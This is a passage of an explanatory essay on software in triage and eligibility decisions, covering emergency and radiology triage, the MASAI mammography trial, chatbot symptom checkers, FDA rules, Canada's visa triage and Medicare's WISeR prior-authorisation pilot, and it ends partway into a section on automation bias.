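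Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is about to test these tools on a larger scale, but there are no results yet. The same federal law requires many adults to prove that they work, do other qualifying activities or are exempt, and requires states to check eligibility at least twice a year. Millions of people in 44 state programmes face a new check by January 2027. According to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026), six agencies have committed to using AI for this and 21 more are considering it.

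More frequent checks will remove more eligible people even if the software makes no mistakes. If 5% of eligible people fail to answer any given request for proof, 5% lose their cover with one check a year, and almost 10% lose it at least once with two (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, assuming that missing one request doesn't affect the chance of missing the other). Software could reduce these losses if it confirmed eligibility from records that the state already holds, because those people would not need to answer a request.

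The health law scholars Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy think AI could help with this kind of work, for example by reading a scanned payslip and passing uncertain cases to staff. They are more wary of letting it judge whether someone is "medically frail" and so exempt, since that depends on how far an illness limits the person's ability to work. They also expect that states using predictive tools will have to choose between the risk of removing eligible people and the risk of federal action for keeping ineligible ones. A state that worries more about federal action will set its tool to flag more people, and some of them will lose their insurance because they didn't answer a letter.

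## Clinical triage by software

Emergency departments can't treat patients strictly in order of arrival, because someone with a sprained wrist may walk in a minute before someone with a heart attack. A nurse therefore assesses each patient soon after they arrive and assigns an urgency level. Under-triage, rating a patient as less urgent than they are, can delay treatment for a serious illness. Over-triage, rating a patient as more urgent than they are, takes up staff and beds that sicker patients need.

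### Urgency levels in the emergency department

Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 for the most urgent patients to level 5 for the least. According to ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage*, staff see high-urgency patients within minutes and often send low-urgency ones to a separate "fast track" area for quick treatment. Level 3 patients, who make up 50% to 70% of all patients, face long waits. A patient rated level 4 instead of level 3 may well go home sooner, but may also get a less thorough examination, because fast-track staff expect minor problems.

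*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that suggests triage levels to nurses in three American emergency departments. It uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems to estimate the risk of needing intensive care or dying in hospital, of needing emergency surgery, and of being admitted. If the risk of intensive care or death, or of emergency surgery, passes a set threshold, the tool suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise the chance of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The suggestion appears within seconds, with a short explanation, and the nurse can assign a different level.

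Suppose Frank Doyle had gone to one of these departments on the day of his fall. His vital signs are normal and his recorded complaint is back pain, so the software suggests level 4. The nurse notices that he can't feel his left foot, which isn't in the model's data, and assigns level 2. If she is rushed and accepts the suggestion instead, he isn't refused treatment, but he goes to the fast track, where a clinician may or may not find the numbness.

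Levin and colleagues compare the six months before each department introduced the tool with the six months after, about 175,000 visits in all.

| Level | Share of patients before | Share of patients after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (high urgency) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 (low urgency) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Of the later patients, 32,300 were at level 4 or 5, compared with the roughly 21,800 expected at the old rate. If the mix of patients was similar, roughly 10,500 people took a quicker route than they would have before. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes.

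Nurses also got better at spotting critically ill patients, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the original study by Taylor and colleagues. More of the patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care had been given a high urgency level at triage, and high-urgency patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Under-triage of the sickest patients therefore seems to have fallen.

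The study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether any of the 10,500 people whom nurses rated lower than before went home with something serious. It also compared two periods instead of randomly assigning patients, and emergency departments vary with the seasons. Levin and colleagues' economic analysis leaves out 3,925 visits in which the patient left before staff had decided whether to admit or discharge them. Some of those patients presumably gave up waiting, and they came closest to being refused care.

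The hospitals' revenue also rose by $15.4 million as they handled 9.6% more visits. The estimated gain in operating margin ranged from $0.9 million to $12.6 million, depending on how costs are counted. Levin and colleagues include staff of two medical technology companies, Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer. A hospital that earns more when patients move faster has a reason to choose thresholds that send more of them to the fast track.

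Nurses made the final choice throughout. Those who usually agreed with the tool did better than the tool alone, while those who often disagreed did worse than it. Taylor and colleagues cautioned that the nurses who agreed may have had better clinical judgment and known when the tool was right. In a Mount Sinai study in New York of 46,912 visits, summarised by the clinical reference service epocrates, nurses correctly predicted 64.8% of hospital admissions and a model predicted 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve its accuracy. But triage nurses also have to consider problems that matter even if the patient goes home that night, such as Doyle's numb foot.

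Good evidence from live use is still scarce. In 2025, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* found only six studies to review, ranging from 146 to 22,272 patients. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of models that predict critical illness or deterioration. When comparing a patient who became critically ill with one who did not, such a model gives the first a higher risk about 87% of the time. This result doesn't establish where to set the risk threshold or whether patients do better.

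In a model of 10,000 visits, Ashour and colleagues also projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more patients wrongly rated as urgent. That is about three or four false alarms for each extra case caught. Most people would accept that trade for themselves, but the false alarms push other patients back in the queue.

Some hospitals leave even less of triage to nurses. Scientific American reports on systems that can reorder an emergency queue "with little human input". This is close to the hospital example that the ICO treats as automated decision-making.

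### Reordering a radiologist's worklist

In radiology, software can change the order in which a specialist reads scans without changing which scans she reads. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes this limit in its definition of radiological triage and notification software. Under the regulation (text on FindLaw), the software notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review, but it does not point to a location in the image and "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The usual way of reading scans stays the default for every patient, and the software only works alongside it (Federal Register, 2020). According to the FDA's product listing, the software gives no information from its analysis beyond the triage and notification.

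Letting software reorder a radiologist's queue is a sensible way to keep advice from becoming a refusal, because the radiologist eventually reads every scan. But the software can still harm patients by delaying their scans. Harrison.ai's triage software for strokes on CT brain scans has a sensitivity of 89.2% on thin slices and 85.7% on thick ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage*. It therefore misses about 11 to 14 of every 100 strokes it is meant to flag. If a scan with an unflagged stroke has four scans ahead of it and each takes six minutes to read, the patient would normally wait 24 minutes. If the software flags three scans further back, these move ahead, and the wait becomes 42 minutes. Brain tissue dies during that extra wait, even if the radiologist then reads the scan perfectly.

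Other stroke patients get their results sooner, and if the flags are mostly right, the hospital may treat more strokes in time. The rule that software may not remove a scan from the queue protects against the worst error but doesn't guarantee anyone a timely reading.

### One reader or two in breast screening

Traditionally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, according to Lund University, AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for them. No woman got a result from software alone.

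The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the trial's earlier results included a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload and a 29% increase in cancers detected. Double reading for 100 women requires 200 readings, and 44% fewer leaves 112. If the whole saving came from dropping second readings, 88 women had one reader and 12 had two.

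Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer women are harmed, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore looked at interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

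The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* also says that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That claim is too confident, because with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates come to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance. The evidence on sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, is firmer. Sensitivity was higher with AI support than the 73.8% in the control group, and epocrates reports that the difference was statistically significant. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not lead to more false alarms.

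This is much stronger evidence than anything available for emergency triage, and it supports using the system. But the results don't separate the effect of marking suspicious spots from the effect of removing a second reader. In an invented example, a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. Two readers find 44 of the cancers. With AI support, radiologists find seven more among the high-scoring scans, partly because of the marks, but miss three among the low-scoring scans that a second reader would have caught. The programme now finds 48 cancers, four more than before, but three women are worse off because the software assigned their scans to one reader instead of two.

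We can't tell from MASAI's overall results whether anything like this happened. Even if it did, a woman who doesn't yet know her score would have good reason to prefer the new arrangement, because her chance of having a cancer found is higher on average. That is a reason to adopt the system, but the system still does more than advise. The radiologist who reads a low-scoring scan may disagree with the software about what the image shows, but only after the software has determined how many people will look at it.

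A trial of health outcomes can't show whether software is acting as a gatekeeper, because triage can save lives and still control access to a human. A screening programme that accepts the benefit can still address the gatekeeping by sending a random sample of low-scoring scans to two readers, to find out what single reading misses, or by letting a worried woman ask for a second reading. Both would use some of the time saved.

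### When a chatbot says to stay at home

If hospital software underestimates how urgent a patient's case is, a nurse in the building may still notice the patient getting worse. Someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms and follows its advice to wait may never reach a clinician. Nobody reviews the exchange, and if the person gets worse at home, the hospital may not know that a chatbot was involved.

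Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 short case descriptions and presented each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Three physicians had independently assigned the correct urgency, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, sometimes advising evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. It did better on cases of intermediate urgency.

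epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) adds that the service correctly recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The dangerous errors included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the early stages of respiratory failure. Playing down the symptoms in the description multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. This is worrying because people who are reluctant to go to hospital often play down their symptoms, and they are also the people most likely to accept advice to stay at home.

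The 52% figure doesn't measure how often the service gets real emergencies wrong. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the test forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and banned clarifying questions. A competent nurse on the phone would also do badly if she couldn't ask whether the patient was short of breath. The paper argues that the format changes how models behave, though its replication doesn't show that ordinary conversation solves the problem. In another respect, the test may be easier than real use, because written case descriptions give a chatbot the relevant facts in an orderly way and frightened people often don't.

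Users cannot rely on a chatbot to indicate when it is unsure. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested each of 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric case descriptions. The chatbots rated an emergency as less urgent than it was only 23 times, but they reported high confidence each time. They reported high confidence in nearly 96% of all their ratings, so they rarely warned users that a rating might be wrong.

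Studies of triage tools in primary care are more reassuring. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17% and over-triage rates between 8% and 29%. None of the studies it covered reported serious harm attributed to AI triage. The rates vary widely partly because the studies defined errors differently, and the study with the lowest under-triage rate may have counted only errors that could cause harm. In another study, with an 11% under-triage rate, none of the under-triaged cases involved life-threatening symptoms, but it included only 126 assessments and could easily have missed a rare but catastrophic error.

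The same review shows that people don't always follow a tool's advice. In one study, 53% of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies had no emergency department visit in the next 48 hours. Some may have judged correctly that they didn't need one, and others may have gone elsewhere or taken a risk. The best argument that a chatbot isn't a gatekeeper is that anyone who distrusts its advice can still go to hospital. That argument fails if a clinic makes its triage tool the only way to request an appointment. A patient who ignores that tool's decision still has no appointment, and a clinician can't overrule it if she never hears about the patient.

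A chatbot's effect also depends on what its users would have done without it. One that sends half of its users with emergencies to hospital may help if all of them would have stayed at home, but may do great harm if all of them would have gone. Case descriptions can't show what users would have done. Sumant Ranji, a patient safety specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that these systems should be judged by how they perform in actual triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

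### Which software the FDA regulates

The FDA reviews medical devices, and some software counts as a device. Congress exempted certain decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, software has to meet four criteria to be exempt:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
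- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The last criterion is closest to the distinction between deciding and advising, and it requires more than a clinician's sign-off. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which inputs the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record. In one of its examples, software ranks treatments for depression but doesn't provide the full clinical studies or identify which studies best match the patient. The FDA regards that software as a device, even though a doctor makes the choice and has plenty of time to do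 so.

The FDA also considers urgency. It reasons that a professional who must act urgently is unlikely to be able to check the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even against other evidence. Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, as is software that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. Radiology triage software is a device regardless of urgency, because it analyses images.

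Two of the FDA's examples could apply to Doyle's back pain. Software that recommends either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon for chronic low back pain can avoid regulation as a medical device if a professional reviews the recommendation. This exemption doesn't cover acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment. By this reasoning, a tool that suggests Doyle's urgency level to a triage nurse on the day of his fall would probably be a device. But according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has still not explained when a decision is "time critical".

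The January 2026 guidance mostly just moved the urgency test from the third criterion, where the 2022 version had discussed it, to the fourth. In a more practical change, the FDA now says it won't enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. This is reasonable for a doctor who would find a list of bad alternatives useless, but it gives her nothing to compare the recommendation with, and the developer has to judge in advance that no other option is appropriate.

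Regulating triage software as a medical device subjects the product to scrutiny. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA refused in April 2026 to exempt several types of radiology AI, including triage software, from its usual review before sale, through which it had cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. Its reasons included variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. These reasons concern safety and effectiveness, and a system like MASAI's could satisfy the FDA on all of them while still determining which women get a second reader. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists emergency triage as a high-risk use because it affects the patient's place in the queue.

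The exemption covers only tools for health professionals, so software that patients use directly doesn't qualify. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, but such tools are left to older policies, under which the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), the paper proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach in principle. A chatbot that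 only gives information can affect a patient's care without any clinician's involvement, as when someone with early respiratory failure follows its advice to wait a day. Yet it might seem to act with little independence, because it can't order a test or cancel an appointment.

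## Letting software approve but not refuse

Some agencies and insurers let software grant a request on its own but require a person to make every refusal. This arrangement, called approve-only automation, has a person make the decisions where a mistake would hurt the claimant most. If software wrongly grants a disability benefit, the agency loses some money, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may lose his house. Claimants who get what they asked for also have little need for a hearing. The VA's automated grants to survivors had many defects but did limited harm.

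Approve-only automation can also reduce the number of wrongful refusals. Suppose 800 eligible people apply for a visa, and officers wrongly refuse one in ten of the eligible applicants whose files they read. If officers read every file, they wrongly refuse 80 people. If software first approves 500 of the eligible applicants, officers wrongly refuse 30 of the remaining 300.

The weak points all concern the people the software does not approve. They have to wait for an official, who may suspect them because the software did not approve them and may be under pressure to hurry or refuse.

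In the visa example, 20% of all applicants are ineligible, but 40% of the 500 left over are. Officers who refuse more often may start to expect a problem in every file. Yet software may pass over an eligible person just because their history is unusual or, as with Doyle's fall, because it misread a date. If officers become so suspicious that they wrongly refuse 20% of the eligible applicants they see, there will be 60 wrongful refusals, down from 80, so applicants as a whole are better off. But the 300 eligible people left over will face twice the risk they faced before the software was introduced.

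The agency also chooses how certain the software must be before it approves anyone. If a stricter setting cuts automatic approvals from 500 to 200, officers review 600 eligible applicants instead of 300. If they still wrongly refuse one in ten, they refuse 60 eligible people instead of 30. The software refuses nobody under either setting, so a ban on automated refusals does not stop an agency from exposing more people to refusal by approving fewer automatically.

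Delay and pressure depend on what the agency does with the time it saves. For example, five caseworkers might each work seven hours a day and together receive 100 claims a day. If half the claims are easy and take six minutes each, and the other half are hard and take 36 minutes each, the work fills the team's day. Software that approves the easy half removes 50% of the files but only 14% of the work. If the agency keeps all five caseworkers, the team gains five hours a day for the backlog. If it cuts the team to three because there are half as many files, either 15 hard claims go undone each day or every hard claim gets about 25 minutes instead of 36.

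### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's immigration department triages visitor visa applications from abroad with software that can approve but not refuse them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's official account of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software is a decision tree that sorts applications into tiers by complexity. For some applications, it also records that the applicant is eligible, meaning that they meet the conditions for a visit. An officer then checks whether anything else, such as a criminal record, bars the person from Canada, and can reconsider eligibility if something turns up. Only officers can refuse an application, and the department says that the officers do not know the system's rules or see its analysis.

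Hiding the analysis is a good safeguard, because an officer can't defer to a recommendation she never sees. Dutch visa officials, by contrast, know which track the software has chosen for each application. But the Canadian safeguard probably can't hide everything, since an officer who has to assess an applicant's eligibility from scratch can presumably infer that the software did not approve that eligibility.

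Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model and praised the decision tree for its transparency. It suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks, but the department kept the trees because they are easier to explain. The review mainly covered the modelling, not how officers decide, so it doesn't show whether officers have become more willing to refuse the remaining applications.

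#### The impact rating

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores a system's risks and assigns it a level from 1 to 4, with stricter requirements at higher levels. The visa system is at level 2, for moderate and reversible effects. That level requires peer review, basic bias tests, a way for people to override the system and a way for applicants to seek recourse.

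The assessment rates the system's effect on applicants' rights and freedoms even lower, as "little to no impact", partly because the system only does triage and automates only positive findings. This reasoning works for applicants whom the software approves but barely addresses those who go to an officer, and the assessment gives few details of how the routing affects what happens to them. The form contributes to this lack of detail, since only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer.

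Das and colleagues argue that the assessment also leaves out what waiting does to people. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. In the posts about visitor visas, applicants compared waiting times and tried to work out how much money in the bank was "enough". One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. Officers had already refused them once, and she feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Another person wrote that the processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390.

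These posts are weak evidence about the software. Only about 5% of them, or roughly 160, fell into the groups specific to visitor visas, and people whose applications go smoothly have less reason to post. The posts also can't show that the triage caused any of the delays. But the criticism of the assessment doesn't depend on them. The department treats a refusal as reversible because the applicant can try again, but a later visa can't undo a missed birth or wedding. The system also speeds up applications that were already simple, so it most helps the people who had the least to worry about.

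#### Chinook and the Federal Court

People often confuse the triage system with Chinook, a tool the department has used since 2018. Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and shows officers a simplified view of an application so that they can decide faster. The department says Chinook isn't AI and doesn't make decisions. Immigration lawyers objected that some officers relied on the simplified view instead of reading the whole application, and that refusals used stock wording that had little to do with the applicant's evidence.

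Chinook is therefore a problem for the approve-only rule even though it does not approve applications. An officer who does not know the triage system's analysis, as the rule intends, can still refuse someone after reading a summary that omits the document that mattered.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man challenged the refusal of a work permit partly because the officer had used Chinook. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and said it would review the refusal for reasonableness and procedural fairness whether or not software had helped. A refusal based on a bad summary can still fail this test, because a decision that ignores important evidence may be unreasonable. But the applicant has to go to court and show the fault in the officer's decision. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the EU's highest court treated the score itself as a decision.

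### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Doctors have rarely needed prior authorisation, which is an insurer's approval before treatment, in traditional Medicare. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington must now either seek approval for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds, or go through a review before Medicare pays.

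One private technology company handles the requests in each state and may use AI to approve them, but a human clinician has to review every denial. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, the companies use AI to issue initial decisions, and a clinician must sign off before a denial becomes formal. A WISeR clinician may therefore start from a denial that the software has already proposed, whereas Canada's software gives officers no view on the applications it doesn't approve. Experiments on reviewers give reason to expect that many clinicians will agree with a proposed denial.

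#### What the vendors earn

Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, puts the maximum share at 20%. At that rate, a company reviewing a request for a $1,000 injection would earn $200 if it denied the request and the denial stood, and nothing if it approved the request.

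CMS has safeguards against this incentive. A company loses its payment when a patient wins on appeal, and *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, adds that CMS will audit the decisions and can expel a company from the pilot. Doctors whose requests usually succeed may also earn an exemption. But EFF found in the released records that low quality scores cut a company's payments by only 5–10%, so the $200 in the example would become $180 at worst. The loss on appeal is a stronger deterrent, but only if patients appeal, and someone in pain who has to wait for a decision may instead pay for the treatment, go elsewhere or give up.

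CMS does have reason to look for waste. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and officials suspect that much of it was fraudulent or unnecessary. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of national spending on the services in the pilot, but only 9% of the patients received them. Another 86% were treated for orthopaedic pain, so most of the patients who now need approval account for a small share of the spending. CMS has also cut the price of skin substitutes nationwide and expects that change alone to reduce spending on them by almost 90%.

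#### The "immediate yes"

Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the vendor in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that there is an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval (*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). That is 88% of the supported requests, not of all requests. Suppose doctors submit 1,000 requests and the data supports 800 of them. The software approves 704 at once and leaves 296 for a clinician, including 96 that the data supports. If the data supports only 500, the software approves 440 and leaves 560, including 60 that the data supports. Friese's figure is good news for most patients with strong requests, but we can't tell from it how many people have to wait or how clinicians handle their requests.

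PYMNTS reports that in Texas, about 62% of requests win approval on first submission and 84% after review. If both figures cover the same requests, Medicare ended up covering 22 of every 38 that failed at first, or more than half. The review corrected the result for those patients, but they had to wait longer for approval.

#### Backlogs and denials

CMS says companies should answer within 72 hours. Its letters to four of the six companies show how far they fell short in the first three months. Hanson describes the letters, which became public in October 2026, and the replies in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

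| Company | What CMS complained of | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | On 6 February, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. |
| Zyter, Arizona | By 27 February, CMS had learned that no decision letters had gone out. | It had joined about a month late, and the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. It said it was meeting the deadlines by 28 February. |
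| Virtix Health, Washington | On 17 March, CMS cited blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | On 20 February, its online portal was still not working, after an extension to 5 February. | None in the released records |

Innovaccer's case shows that automatic approval is of little use if it doesn't reach the doctor. About a month before the launch, the company told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve all requests automatically until the software was ready. Of the ways approve-only software can fail, this is the easiest on patients. But doctors also need a tracking number before they can schedule the procedure, and in March one complained of waiting more than a month and a half for it. Another had watched three patients cry at the bedside because no answer had come.

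According to the records, two companies also denied more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. These numbers are high, but CMS chose services it thought doctors were overusing, so one would expect some denials. The numbers don't show how many of the denials were wrong. To find out, CMS would need independent clinicians to reassess a random sample.

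Individual cases suggest that the clinician's review doesn't always work. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, said he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. An Arizona doctor asked for an injection in a patient's neck and received a denial about the middle of the back. KFF Health News reports that doctors suspect AI of making up such details, while Friese said he hadn't heard of any hallucinations. A person may have made these mistakes. Either way, a clinician was supposed to review each denial before it went out, and anyone who compared it with the patient's file should have noticed the error.

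In Washington, hospitals reported that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approval. The state's hospital association collected these figures in April, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, published them. They come from three hospital systems with 16 locations, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*, so they may not represent the six states. But CMS, which has no interest in exaggerating the problem, confirmed in its letters that there were long delays elsewhere too.

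CMS responds that software doesn't deny anyone care because licensed clinicians make all the decisions not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. Abe Sutton, who leads the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, said that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care" and that the companies were clearing the payment backlogs. The letters cover only January to March, so he may be right that the worst problems came from a hurried start. They also don't establish that anyone lost necessary treatment. But CMS's point about clinicians only addresses who denies requests, and much of the harm that doctors describe comes from requests that nobody had yet denied.

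#### Who decides, and whether the pilot will survive

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, ruled on whether CMS should have sent the pilot to Congress before starting it. The ruling, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), describes how a denial works. The technology company reviews the request and tells Medicare's regional payment contractor the result. If the company hasn't approved the request, the contractor denies the claim, so the company's review determines the denial even though the contractor formally issues it. The patient can then appeal.

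GAO concluded, in words Hanson quotes, that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. This finding is about the companies, not their software, so it doesn't contradict CMS's statement that clinicians make the denials. Those clinicians review denials for a company that earns more when the denials stand. The health department argued that its notice was only guidance and so did not have to go to Congress, but GAO rejected that argument.

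Congress has not stopped the pilot. The House Appropriations Committee voted in June to bar federal money for it, but that spending bill stalled. In July the Senate voted along party lines, 46–50, against taking up a repeal, as Olsen reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026). A temporary spending law then left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could still end the pilot, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. Unless Congress ends it, the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more services and regions.

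### State laws on insurers

Private insurers have used prior authorisation for much longer. Of those that answered a survey by state insurance regulators, 84% use AI or machine learning for some of their work. Many US states now bar insurers from denying care by AI alone. Four states passed such laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more that passed laws in 2026 on AI in coverage decisions: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Some of these laws don't take effect until 2027 or 2028.

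The laws mostly create approve-only automation without calling it that. Iowa, for example, lets insurers use AI to review a request first but requires a qualified person to make the final decision. An insurer can follow a rule like this and still have all the weak points described above, though some states require more.

| Weak point | What some states add | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
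| Delay | Iowa and Washington bar AI as the sole basis for delaying a request. | A request can wait for weeks because the insurer has too few reviewers. |
| Suspicion of the cases left over | Utah requires insurers to base denials on a reviewer's independent medical judgment. | The reviewer may still know that the software did not approve the request. |
| Pressure on reviewers | Washington requires annual reports on denials that involved AI. Maryland requires quarterly reports on denials and lets its insurance commissioner investigate large increases. | Reports can reveal a rise in denials but not how long anyone spent on each file. |

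The ban on delay matters because few laws on automated decisions mention delay. But the word "sole" weakens it, much as "solely" weakens Article 22 of the GDPR. If software puts a request at the back of the queue and a shortage of staff keeps it there, the insurer can argue that the software wasn't the only cause. None of the requirements that RISE lists sets a minimum time for a review or stops an insurer from paying a vendor more for denying more requests. The reporting rules may still help, since a regulator who saw one company deny more than half of its requests would at least know which company to investigate.

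The laws also leave out many decisions and many patients. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) points out that almost all of them concern medical necessity, or whether a particular patient needs a treatment. They may not cover administrative denials, such as those based on a plan exclusion, so software might be allowed to refuse a claim alone if the reason isn't medical. Most workers with employer insurance are in plans their employer funds itself, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override many state laws on AI, though it is unclear whether that would include these.

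State insurance laws don't govern traditional Medicare. Since June, Washington State has barred insurers from relying on AI alone to delay a request, but that rule doesn't help a Medicare patient there who has been waiting two months for an injection under WISeR.

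## What human reviewers do with a recommendation

Rules that let software approve but not refuse rely on a person to stop wrongful refusals. Frank Doyle's caseworker has that job when she opens a summary that recommends refusing him. She will probably agree with it, for one or more of four reasons:

- The recommendation is right.
- Seeing it first has shaped how she reads the rest of the file. Psychologists call this anchoring: people start from the answer in front of them and don't move far enough away from it.
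- Disagreeing takes more work, such as writing a justification.
- Disagreeing exposes her to blame. If she grants the benefit and Doyle turns out to be working, her manager may ask why she ignored the software. If she wrongly refuses him, she can point out that the software recommended it.

These reasons need different remedies. Training in spotting errors won't help a caseworker who already knows the summary is wrong but doesn't have half an hour to write the report.

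A reviewer's rate of agreement with software doesn't show whether she is catching its errors. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and two reviewers each override ten, so both agree with it 90% of the time. The first overrides the ten wrong ones, leaving no errors. The second overrides ten at random, so on average she corrects one error and creates nine, leaving 18 errors where the software alone would have made ten.

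### Seeing the answer first

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that announced most events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events.

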